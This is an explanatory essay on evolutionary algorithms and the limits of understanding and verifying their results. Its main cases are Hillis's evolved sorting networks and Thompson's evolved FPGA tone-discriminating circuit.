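# Problem solving by evolutionary computation, and whether its results stay within human understanding and control

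## How evolutionary algorithms solve problems, and the two worries about them

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating biological evolution. Its basic tool, the evolutionary algorithm, keeps a set of candidate solutions, varies them, scores them and builds the next set from the better ones. A person states what a good solution has to achieve, and the computer searches for one. Engineers have applied the method to jet turbines, gas pipelines and communications networks. One branch, genetic programming, evolves computer programs or the instructions for building a structure such as a circuit. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that Koza rated as competitive with human work.

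Evolutionary algorithms can produce solutions that nobody designed, which makes them attractive but also makes people uneasy. The computer scientist John Holland (1992) wrote in his *Scientific American* article *Genetic Algorithms* that researchers might "breed" programs that solve problems "even when no person can fully understand their structure". People may not understand a solution they didn't design, and it is unclear how much they control the process that produced it.

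### The loop, run by hand

The simplest version, as Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, sets it out, represents each candidate as a string of ones and zeros and goes through these steps:

1. The program creates a population of strings at random.
2. An evaluator, which is a program or apparatus that tests candidates, gives each string a score. The score is the string's fitness, and the rule behind it is the fitness function.
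3. The program picks parents, with a better chance for strings of higher fitness.
4. It makes new strings from the parents. This step is variation. Crossover (or recombination) cuts two parents at the same point and swaps their tails, and mutation flips a bit here and there at random.
5. The new strings replace the old ones, and the program returns to step 2.

Each pass is a generation. A typical run has a population of 50 to 1,000 and lasts for 50 to 500 generations or more.

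Mitchell's much smaller illustration has four strings of eight bits. The fitness function counts the ones, so the best possible string is 11111111. The starting strings score 2, 6, 1 and 3. Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice in proportion to its fitness, so 11101110, with six of the population's twelve ones, takes up half the wheel. Suppose four spins pair 11101110 with 00110100, and then 11101110 again with 00100000. Crossing the first pair after the first bit gives 10110100 and 01101110. The second pair does not cross (in Mitchell's settings a pair crosses 70% of the time), so the program copies both strings. Mutation then happens to flip a one to a zero in each of two offspring.

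Mitchell's example stops there, but we can work out the next generation. The slices of the wheel are now 3/14, 5/14, 1/14 and 5/14. Suppose the spins pair 10110000 with 01101110, and then the two copies of 01101110 with each other. A cut after the first bit turns 10110000 and 01101110 into 11101110 and 00110000. Crossing the two identical strings changes nothing, and this time no bit mutates.

| Start | After one generation | After two generations |
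|---|---|---|
| 00000110 (2) | 10110000 (3) | 11101110 (6) |
| 11101110 (6) | 01101110 (5) | 00110000 (2) |
| 00100000 (1) | 00100000 (1) | 01101110 (5) |
| 00110100 (3) | 01101110 (5) | 01101110 (5) |
| average 3 | average 3.5 | average 4.5 |

The best string disappeared in the first generation, and crossover rebuilt it from pieces in the second. Crossover moves ones between strings but never adds any, so the average rose because selection copied the better strings more often. The four parents in the first round had 16 ones between them, against 12 in the population, and the two mutations then removed two. No string in the table has a one in the last position, so selection and crossover alone could never get past 11111110. Holland describes mutation, at a rate of roughly one symbol in 10,000, as insurance against such dead ends.

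The loop that finds eight ones stays the same when the evaluator is an engine simulation. Holland reports such a case from General Electric and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. A jet turbine has at least 100 design variables, which gives more than 10³⁸⁷ combinations. Fitness measured how well a design satisfied about 50 constraints, such as the smoothness of the walls and the pressure of the flow, and each simulation took about 30 seconds. An engineer working alone had taken about eight weeks to reach a satisfactory design. With an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from experience, an engineer got twice the improvement in under a day. Such systems then stop finding improvements, because further gains require changing many variables at once and people cannot work out the combined effects. The evolutionary search started from the expert system's designs and reached three times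 the manual improvement in two days.

At 30 seconds a design, one workstation can test at most 5,760 designs in two days, so the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. It also had a good starting point. Holland, who had every reason to praise the method, concluded that it is best at finding promising regions and that more standard methods should do the fine adjustment.

### Turing's experimenter and Holland's populations

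In a 1948 essay that Koza quotes, Alan Turing named three routes to machine intelligence, one of them a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it, instead of waiting for a chance mutation.

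Turing's sketch has one machine at a time. As Koza points out, it has no population and nothing like sexual recombination. Others who ran evolution on computers in the 1960s also started without recombination. Rechenberg's "evolution strategies", which he used to optimise devices such as airfoils, began with one parent and one mutated offspring. Holland blamed the poor results of the earliest attempts on their reliance on mutation. In his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, he made a population and crossover central to the method he called the "genetic algorithm".

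Holland reasoned that good solutions contain good parts. Testing the string 11011001 also tests every pattern it contains, such as "begins with 11" or "begins and ends with 1", so a few thousand strings test a far larger number of patterns. Patterns that raise fitness spread through the population. Crossover combines patterns from different parents, but it also breaks patterns up. In a six-bit string, a random cut separates the first two bits one time in five and the two end bits every time, so the argument holds best for patterns whose bits are close together. How far real adaptive systems follow these principles is still in dispute, according to *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on Holland's work.

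Engineers ordinarily design from the top down, splitting a problem into parts that can each be understood and then assembling them. Floyd (1979), in *The Paradigms of Programming*, gives the example of solving simultaneous linear equations. The programmer divides the job into a stage that puts the equations into triangular form, so that the last one has a single unknown, and a stage that works back through them one unknown at a time. The programmer then divides those stages again until each piece is simple enough to write directly. The programmer could state the purpose of every piece of the finished program. An evolved program comes with no such explanation, because its pieces survived only as parts of whole programs that scored well. Some researchers argue that, for this reason, evolution can use designs that top-down methods cannot reach. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*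 rates genetic algorithms as superb for open-ended exploration, but no better than their competitors at the deliberate, long-term design that engineers mostly do.

### What people still supply

An ordinary run involves many human decisions. Eiben and Smith observed in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (2015) that only two components depend on the particular problem: the encoding, which turns a string into a candidate solution, and the fitness function. The other components are available ready-made, but someone still has to choose the population size and the rates of crossover and mutation, and Mitchell warns that success often depends greatly on such details.

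The encoding is difficult to design. Holland notes that random changes to the text of a program in Fortran, an early programming language, usually produce something that is not a program at all. The encoding also determines what the search can find. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. They wrote a strategy as 64 bits, one for each possible history of the last three plays. That allows 2⁶⁴ strategies, about 18 quintillion, but none can take earlier plays into account.

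Axelrod and Forrest used a strategy's average payoff as its fitness. The algorithm soon produced "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, and which people already knew to be very effective. It then produced a better strategy, which exploited opponents who kept cooperating after a betrayal and returned to tit for tat against the rest. Axelrod and Forrest had not programmed that strategy in, but they had chosen payoff as the only measure of success. An evaluator that also penalised exploitation would have produced a different result.

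People also provide the computing time and decide when to stop, usually without knowing whether a better solution exists. Eiben and Smith call evolutionary algorithms "approximizers" for this reason. They add that a solver built by hand for one problem will often do better, though it might take years to build. People then decide whether to use the result, such as whether to build a turbine designed in a simulation.

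### Not understanding and not controlling

In *Out of Control* (1994), a book about machines and systems that behave like living things, Kevin Kelly describes two worries about evolved software. The computer designer Danny Hillis hoped to evolve software that would fly aeroplanes, and Kelly predicted that it would work flawlessly and that nobody would understand it. The biologist Tom Ray had a population of evolving programs, and Kelly wrote of them that "there is no telling them what trick to work on next". Kelly treats both worries as part of the same trade-off, "We trade power for control", but they are separate. Hillis's imagined software does the job people set for it, by means they cannot follow. Nobody sets the job for Ray's programs, and that problem would remain even if every line of their code were easy to read.

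Understanding and control can be lost separately, as gardening shows. A gardener who saves seed each year from the best-scented sweet peas may have no idea which genes produce the scent, but still decides which plants breed. The same gardener may know that bindweed spreads by regrowing from broken bits of root and still be unable to get rid of it. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't.

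Even a breeder can't fully control what evolves. Kelly recounts that when a student asked the biologist Stuart Kauffman how one can be sure that a system will not evolve things one doesn't want, Kauffman replied, "You can't." That is too strong for known side effects, which the fitness function can penalize, as some of the turbine's 50 constraints did. But the problem remains for side effects that nobody thought to list.

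In practice, a lack of understanding can turn into a lack of control because machines act faster than people, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. People may work out how a machine performed its task only long after it has finished, when their criticism can no longer prevent harm. Wiener therefore wanted understanding to keep pace with performance. How much this matters depends on whether people can inspect the result of a search before it is used. Inspectors can take as long as they need to check a turbine design, but they have no time to check a result that a machine acts on immediately.

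### Verification and understanding

Inspectors can verify that a result is correct or meets its specification without understanding it. Understanding a result means being able to explain why it works and predict what it will do in new conditions. The turbine engineers could confirm in 30 seconds, at least in simulation, that a design met its constraints, without being able to explain why that combination of 100 settings performed better than similar ones.

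Holland's example of an easy check is testing whether a program sorts numbers into ascending order. The evaluator does not need to know how the program works, only to see whether each number in the output is larger than the one before. But a program that ignored its input and always printed 1, 2, 3 would pass this test, so the evaluator must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Sorting one list correctly also does not guarantee that the program will sort the next. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, so success on a few thousand trial lists is good evidence, but not proof, that a program can sort them all. A mathematical proof would settle the matter, as would trying every order if the program works purely by comparing the numbers.

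Understanding comes in degrees, and a person can be able to predict what a program will do without being able to explain why. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also knew that people may learn little about a program from its behaviour alone. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Turing could have worked it out because he had written the program. Nobody designs an evolved program line by line, so nobody can work out its replies from memory of the design. People can test it on as many inputs as they like and can often read every line,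 but they have to work out afterwards why those lines are there, and they may not succeed.

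## Hillis's evolved sorting networks

A sorting network sorts numbers with a fixed list of comparisons. The numbers sit on parallel lines, and each comparator joins two lines and swaps their numbers if the larger one is on the upper line. Because the list doesn't depend on the numbers, engineers can build it directly into a chip. Fewer comparators make a smaller chip or a shorter program, and since the 1960s researchers have competed to find the smallest network for each number of inputs. Danny Hillis used an evolutionary algorithm on the problem around 1990, and Kelly's prediction about unreadable aviation software grew out of that work.

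### Four lines and sixteen lines

Four inputs need five comparators. Here the numbers 4, 2, 3 and 1 start on lines 1 to 4:

| Lines compared | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The reason this works for any four numbers is easy to explain. The first two comparators put the smaller number of each pair on the upper line. The third compares those two smaller numbers and sends the smallest to line 1. The fourth compares the two larger numbers and sends the largest to line 4. Only the middle two can still be out of order, and the last comparator sorts them.

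The minimum number of comparators is much harder to determine for 16 lines. Hillis (1990) recounts in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* that Bose and Nelson found a network of 65 comparators in 1962 and conjectured that this was the minimum. Two years later, Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, found a network with 63. In 1969 Shapiro found one with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60, which is still the smallest known.

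### The first runs

Hillis used the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 65,536 processors that his company built, to evolve a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. Each network's genome had 60 places, with two instructions at each place. Where the two matched, the network got one comparator, and where they differed it got two, so a network could have 60 to 120 comparators. Hillis allowed the longer networks because he thought it might be easier to shorten a correct network than to repair a short faulty one. He set the minimum at 60 to match Green's network, so the search could equal the human record but not beat it.

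Hillis also gave the search a head start. Most of the smallest known 16-input networks begin with the same 32 comparators, so he started every network in the first generation with them and filled only the remaining places at random. Kelly's *Out of Control* omits this. It describes each program as starting from a random sequence of instructions, with "blind dumb evolution" doing the designing.

A network's fitness was the share of a random sample of test lists that it sorted correctly, so imperfect networks received partial credit. The four-line network without its last comparator, for example, sorts 8 of the 24 possible orders. The better half of the population became parents and mated with near neighbours on a grid. The best network from these runs had 65 comparators, the same number as Bose and Nelson's.

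### Test cases that evolve

Hillis could see the runs stall on the grid. One good solution, or a few equally good ones, appeared early and spread until each dominated its own area. Crosses between areas produced networks that did not work, and progress usually stopped. Any improvement would have required changes that first made the networks worse, and selection removed those changes.

The tests also stopped being informative after a few generations, because nearly all the surviving networks could sort nearly all the test lists. A network that fails on one list in 5,000 will pass a random sample of 20 lists about 99.6% of the time, and it will then get the same score as a perfect network.

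Hillis's remedy was to evolve the tests as well. He set up a second population, which he called parasites, on the same grid. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and its fitness was the number of those lists that the network at the same grid point failed to sort. When a faulty network spread, lists that exposed its fault therefore spread too. The network's score then fell, and networks without the fault became more common. In *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, part of a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis compared this to a climber stuck on a small hill. The test cases made the hill collapse, so the climber had to move to another one.

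Runs with fixed criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving tests were still progressing after tens of thousands. Each generation also took less computation with evolving tests, because a few well-chosen lists were enough to test the networks.

| 16-input network | Comparators |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher; Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
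| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, without evolving tests | 65 |
| Hillis, with evolving tests | 61 |

Kelly took the result as proof that evolution can surpass ordinary human skill. The evolved network did beat three of the four human results, but people had worked out its first 32 comparators. Comparing Hillis's runs with and without evolving tests is more informative, because both kinds had the same task. However, the runs with evolving tests could go on for tens of thousands of generations, while the others stopped at 5,000 or earlier. The others had usually stalled by then, so more time alone would probably not have helped them much. Hillis called the results preliminary.

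Evolving tests can also become so hard that every network fails all of them. Every network then gets the same score, so selection cannot favor the better ones, a problem researchers call disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) describes a remedy that rewards tests for being less severe, and its results on sorting networks suggest that this can help. Hillis no longer picked the tests himself, but he still wrote the rule that scored them and needed another way to establish that the final network was correct.

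### Reading every line

The 1990 paper does not discuss whether anyone could explain the evolved networks. Five years later, in *Close to the Singularity*, Hillis described an evolved program that sorted perfectly and added, "I'm unable to tell you how it works." In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, another part of the 2016 Web of Stories interview, he said he could see every line of code in the sorting programs he had evolved, "but I couldn't explain how they worked". He meant that he couldn't give a story of causes and effects that shows why a particular sequence of instructions should sort numbers.

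Hillis may not have been talking about the networks in the paper, since the 1995 description doesn't match them well. The procedure it describes starts from a hundred million random sequences of instructions, keeps the best 10% and makes new programs by exchanging subroutines, whereas the paper's experiment uses 65,536 networks, keeps the best half and supplies the first 32 comparators. He may have been simplifying for a general audience, or he may have run other experiments.

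The 2016 remark most likely refers to the 1990 networks, though Hillis never says so outright. Later in the same interview he mentions "those sorting programs that I said" and explains that they got much better once he evolved test sequences to find their bugs. The paper describes the same experiment, and the word "programs" fits because people usually run sorting networks as programs.

Part of such a network can be explained. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (Wang, 2025) describes the opening of a good 16-input network by Van Voorhis. If the lines are labelled in binary from 0000 to 1111, each of the first four layers compares lines whose labels differ in one particular digit, so the lines correspond to the corners of a four-dimensional cube and the comparators to its edges. The fifth layer compares lines whose labels have the same number of ones. A four-dimensional cube has 32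 edges, and Hillis supplied 32 comparators, so his opening was very probably this four-layer pattern. If so, the part he found inexplicable would be what evolution added.

Other methods also produce such parts. Wang built a 28-input network with 13 layers, one fewer than the previous best, by stacking the openings of a 16-input and a 12-input network and adding a sixth layer one comparator at a time. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then filled in layers 7 to 13. The whole computation took less than 20 minutes on a desktop computer. As in Hillis's runs, the opening drew on human knowledge and a machine search completed the network.

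### Checking every string

A computer can check that a sorting network works even if nobody can explain how. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every string of zeros and ones of a given length will sort any list of that length. Sixteen numbers can come in about 21 trillion orders, but the computer only has to test the 65,536 strings of 16 zeros and ones.

To prove this, suppose a network wrongly leaves a 7 above a 5 when sorting some list. We can replace each number in the original list with 0 if it is 5 or less and with 1 if it is more. Comparators respond only to which number is larger, so the zeros and ones follow the same routes as the numbers they replaced. (Where two zeros or two ones meet, a swap makes no difference.) The network therefore leaves a 1 above a 0, so it fails on a string of zeros and ones. This means that a network that sorts every such string sorts every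 list. The four-line network without its last comparator sorts 12 of the 16 possible strings but fails on others, such as 0101.

The principle also shows how much Hillis's head start helped. After the cube pattern, the number on a line can never exceed the number on a line whose label has ones in all the same positions plus others. Only 168 of the 65,536 strings fit that rule. If Hillis did start with this pattern, the evolved comparators had to sort only those 168.

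Recent searches rely on the same check at a larger scale. In Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* (2026), AI agents looked for a 31-input network with fewer than the record 180 comparators. Their verifier tried all 2,147,483,648 strings in about 8 to 15 seconds. The agents wrote evolutionary searches that started from the record network, and one of these first tried each candidate on 1,024 strings that earlier candidates had failed. Like Hillis's parasites, these strings saved a lot of testing, raising the search's speed from about 52,000 candidates a second on each processor core to 300,000. Another search kept 60 comparators fixed and rearranged 119 more until only one of the remaining 28,024 unsorted patterns still came out wrong. It got no further, and the project ended in a tie at 180. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* reports that a search program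 did reduce the smallest known size for every number of inputs from 18 through 29.

Each extra input doubles the number of strings. At the speed of Ganesan's verifier, a 60-input network would take more than a century to check. Batcher's method sorts two halves separately and then merges them. A proof that the merge works covers every size, so an engineer who understands the method can trust a network that is too large to test.

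The principle also applies only to programs that do nothing except compare and swap at fixed places. A more general program could count the ones in its input and print that many ones after the zeros. It would pass every zero-one test but could not sort 3, 1, 2. If the programs Hillis described in 1995 were of this general kind, his tests could give good evidence that they worked, but not the proof available for a network.

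### Kelly's forecast

In Kelly's *Out of Control*, Hillis proposes evolving aviation software in the same way, with small parasitic programs searching for ways to crash the plane. He would rather fly with the software that survived, which would have been "tested ruthlessly", than with software he had written himself. Kelly expected the result to be a tangle of 5 million strands, of which perhaps 2 million would be needed. He also imagined an evolved telephone system that no human could troubleshoot and that would repair itself. He was responding to the problem that programs were getting too large to test thoroughly. In the summer of 1990, three faulty lines among about 2 million had caused telephone outages across the United States.

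When people were alarmed by the idea of such an aeroplane, Hillis replied that they already trust human pilots without knowing how pilots' brains work. That is true, but airlines have long experience of how people fail, and nobody has comparable experience with a newly evolved program. Airlines limit pilots' working hours because tired pilots make mistakes, and they put two pilots in the cockpit.

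Flight software also has no equivalent of the 65,536 strings. Parasites can present only conditions that the simulator can represent, and a program may come to depend on something that all the tests have in common. Ganesan gives a small hardware example, in which AI agents redesigned part of a chip to use 78% less energy per operation. The new design's output matched the original's exactly in every test, but it works only if data arrives in a particular rhythm, as it did in all the tests. People knew about this dependence because the agents had noted it in their notebook, but evolution produces no such notes.

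As far as is publicly known, no airliner yet flies on control software evolved in the way Hillis proposed. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that airborne software is safe. Developers who follow it must trace the code to written requirements and remove code that serves none. For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, they must also show that their tests exercise the code's individual decisions and the conditions behind them. Kelly's program, with 3 million strands that do nothing, could not meet these requirements.

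Hillis's evolving test cases, which he called parasites, have had more success than his evolved programs. Developers of web browsers and operating systems routinely look for crashes with fuzzers, which mutate test inputs and keep the ones that reach new parts of the code. Only the inputs evolve, and engineers can still read and repair the software being tested.

Kelly was more accurate in predicting that people would come to use software that nobody can explain, although most of it has come from training neural networks. Hillis himself made the comparison with neural networks in Web of Stories, saying that researchers know in principle how a network recognises objects but would struggle to explain how it recognises any particular one. He doubted that complete knowledge of the parts would help. Biologists have mapped every nerve cell in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only a few hundred,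 but according to Hillis they still can't explain how its nervous system works.

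## Thompson's evolved circuit

A computer can check one of Hillis's networks completely because a comparator behaves exactly as defined. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit from parts with no such guarantee. In the mid-1990s he tested thousands of candidate circuits on a real chip, where a candidate could score well through any physical effect in the silicon, including effects that no circuit diagram shows. The resulting circuit became a standard example of a machine-made design that nobody understands, although Thompson later explained much of it.

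### A hundred cells and no clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new bits into its memory. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he describes an early version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbours and combines some of them with a simple logical function such as AND. It then sends each neighbour either the result or an incoming signal unchanged.

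The experiment used only a corner of the chip, 10 cells by 10 cells. Each cell's settings take 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits describes a whole circuit. There are more than 10⁵⁴¹ such strings, and none can damage the chip, so the program could try any of them.

The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both were square waves, which jump between a high and a low voltage. The output had to stay at 5 volts during one tone and at 0 volts during the other. An engineer would normally give the circuit a clock, a steady pulse that keeps the parts in step, and count the ticks in each cycle of the tone. Thompson supplied no clock and no timing components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 billionths of a second, and even one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 20,000 times as long. According to Thompson, many people thought the task impossible.

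The evolutionary algorithm was fairly ordinary. It began with 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the best string averaged twice as many offspring as the middle one. It crossed pairs of parents 70% of the time, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

### The fitness formula

To score a candidate, the apparatus loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a random order. An integrator, a device that adds up voltage over time, took one reading of the output for each burst. The formula was:

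fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

Here k₁ is 1/30,730.746 and k₂ is 1/30,527.973. A circuit scores well if its average output differs greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference, so either tone can be the one that produces 5 volts. Thompson allowed either arrangement on the principle that a problem with more solutions is easier to solve.

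The odd-looking constants correct a measurement error. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Judging by the constants, it read about 0.7% higher for a copied 1 kHz tone than for the other tone. With equal constants, this error gave copying circuits a small score, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson measured the error and chose constants that cancelled it.

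Thompson had also tried a cruder evaluator, which recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. Those runs failed. The evaluator had to reward very small improvements, and Thompson remarked that developing such an evaluator can be hard in itself.

| Generation | Output during 1 kHz | Output during 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 volts | steady 5 volts |
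| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high | mostly low |
| 2,800 | steady low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 0 volts, apart from rare spikes | 5 volts, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | steady 0 volts | steady 5 volts |

By generation 1,100 the best circuit held an almost perfect 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone, but 300 generations later this steady output had gone. Thompson wrote that the new waveforms would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly. Designers normally follow rules that drive its output to one of two extremes, representing 1 or 0. The fitness function did not require circuits to follow those rules, and the circuits at this intermediate stage produced voltages between the extremes.

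Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. Testing one candidate took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks. He was busy with another project and wrote that the experiment "consumed no human time", though this leaves out the work on the evaluator.

### The cells with no connection

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the wires and found that only about half of the cells had any path to the output. A program then clamped cells at random, fixing each one's result at 0 or 1. It released a cell if performance fell and otherwise left it clamped. Some cells in one corner had so little effect that the program detected no harm as it clamped them one by one, but the clamps together caused a visible fault. Thompson judged those cells himself, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

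The working circuit had 32 cells. A few had no wired path to the output, yet clamping them to a fixed value made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Later accounts exaggerated this finding. Davidson (1997), in the *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, counted 32 essential cells and "a further five" unconnected ones, and reported that the circuit stopped working without them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) put the total at 37 and stated that disabling any one of the five left the chip unable to tell the tones apart. According to Thompson's paper, the circuit uses 32 cells. Clamping an unconnected cell in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a small delay. One cell at the bottom right did matter a great deal. Its own output was unused,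 but two working connections passed through it.

Thompson also tested the circuit outside the conditions in which it had evolved. At its usual temperature of about 31°C, its output was a steady 5 volts for every frequency tested above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin for both tones. He then warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched and made the output flicker for one of the two tones. The circuit worked perfectly only across the range of about 10°C that had occurred during the evolutionary run.

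Next, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 area of the same chip. The cells there were nominally identical, but the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had a perfect circuit again. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, its best circuit also lost fitness, but another member worked perfectly.

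### What top-down design rules out

Thompson argued from the experiment that to design such a circuit on paper, a person would need equations for the electrical and magnetic interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it, and would have to account for all of them at every stage. Nobody can do that, so engineers work from the top down and restrict how the parts of a system may affect each other. A clock is one such restriction, since it gives every gate time to settle before other parts use its output.

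These rules make design possible, but they exclude most of the circuits that a chip could hold. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need the rules because it measures what a whole circuit does instead of predicting it. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesize that conventional methods stay within limited regions of the space of possible designs, and that evolutionary algorithms can reach some of the other regions, which may contain better designs.

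The tone circuit supports the claim about reaching other regions. It has many loops in which a signal feeds back without a clock, which the rules of digital design forbid. It is harder to judge whether the circuit is better than a human design. Davidson wrote that it had fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have used, but Thompson's paper gives no such figure and doesn't compare the circuit with one built by an engineer. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim a significant saving in silicon, but added that "genius designers" might always prove such claims wrong.

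The restrictions also help a circuit tolerate changes in temperature and differences between chips, which his argument leaves out. A conventional processor typically works from −20°C to 80°C, as Davidson notes, because its designers set the clock slow enough for the gates to settle at any of those temperatures. The same design also works on every chip of its type. Thompson gave up this tolerance when he gave up the restrictions. The run rewarded circuits for using whatever was present, including conditions particular to one corner of one chip in one warm room. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes another evolved circuit that relied on its surroundings, which worked by picking up the hum of a nearby computer.

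Thompson proposed making tolerance part of the fitness function. He would score each candidate on its performance across about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. The quick recovery after the move suggested that this could work, but he did not promise success, because no set of tests can include every combination of conditions. Thompson and Layzell (2000) returned to the problem in a paper on evolving robustness. A search that tests for robustness still has more freedom than an engineer, but someone has to think of each condition the circuit must survive.

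### How the circuit works

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." In 1999 he and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained most of the circuit and isolated the part they could not explain. Damn Interesting was therefore out of date when it reported in 2007 that nobody knew how the circuit worked.

Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved system may have no parts with separate jobs. They asked narrower questions, such as whether the circuit would keep working, rather than what each part was for. They varied the input and the temperature, simulated the circuit, and rebuilt it from separate small chips. They also measured its power consumption and brought internal signals out to a pin, although bringing out the signals sometimes stopped the circuit from working. Finally, they searched the evolutionary run for the first ancestor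 with the ability.

They started by reading the cells as ordinary logic gates. The diagram had three sections, which they labelled A, B and C. A high input breaks all the feedback loops in A and B. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 whenever either of its inputs is 1, so a signal coming round a loop can't pass through it. A and B stop changing within 20 billionths of a second. C contains a loop that holds the output at its current value.

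They then found that the circuit measures the length of each pulse, which is about 500 millionths of a second in a 1 kHz square wave and about 50 millionths in a 10 kHz wave. The output changes only when a pulse ends, and it settles on the right value within 200 billionths of a second. The circuit somehow measures the pulse even though nothing in it changes for almost the pulse's whole length.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They monitored at least one signal in every loop while the circuit was telling pulses apart, and saw no change. They also built a detector from two spare cells to catch changes too short to show up at the pin, and it detected none. Neither the simulated circuit nor the one built from separate chips could do the task.

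The best clue came from an ancestor, the first circuit in the run to respond to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two rates depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits have identical logic diagrams and differ only in details that should have no effect, such as which wire leads to an input that the cell ignores. The new ability therefore came from the physical properties of the chip rather than the circuit's logic.

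The final circuit works in a similar way. When a pulse ends, section A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 billionths of a second of that oscillation depend on the length of the pulse. Sections B and C turn the difference into a steady 5 or 0 volts. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this second stage in simulation. It relies on exact delays in the wires leading from A. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside those wires and fine-tune the timing. Changing the delays in the simulation caused much the same faults as clamping the cells.

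They could not explain how A "remembers" the length of the pulse. Something in the chip changes slowly while none of the gates are switching, so A starts from a different state. They ruled out hidden signals, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between its two values. They guessed that a small charge gradually builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon where the chip's designers never meant to store one, but they could not confirm this.

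### Ruling out a late failure

Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, asked in Davidson's article how acceptable an evolved part would be in a safety-critical system if nobody knew how it worked, and who could be sued if it failed. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss chip researcher, replied that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either, and that Intel's Pentium had been on sale for a year before anyone found its bug. The two agreed that exhaustive testing was the answer.

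Circuits with feedback can run normally for a long time and then, without any outside cause, switch to a different pattern of behaviour, sometimes permanently. Even careful testing can miss this kind of fault. Thompson's evaluator tested each candidate for five seconds, so selection could not have ruled out a circuit that would fail after a month.

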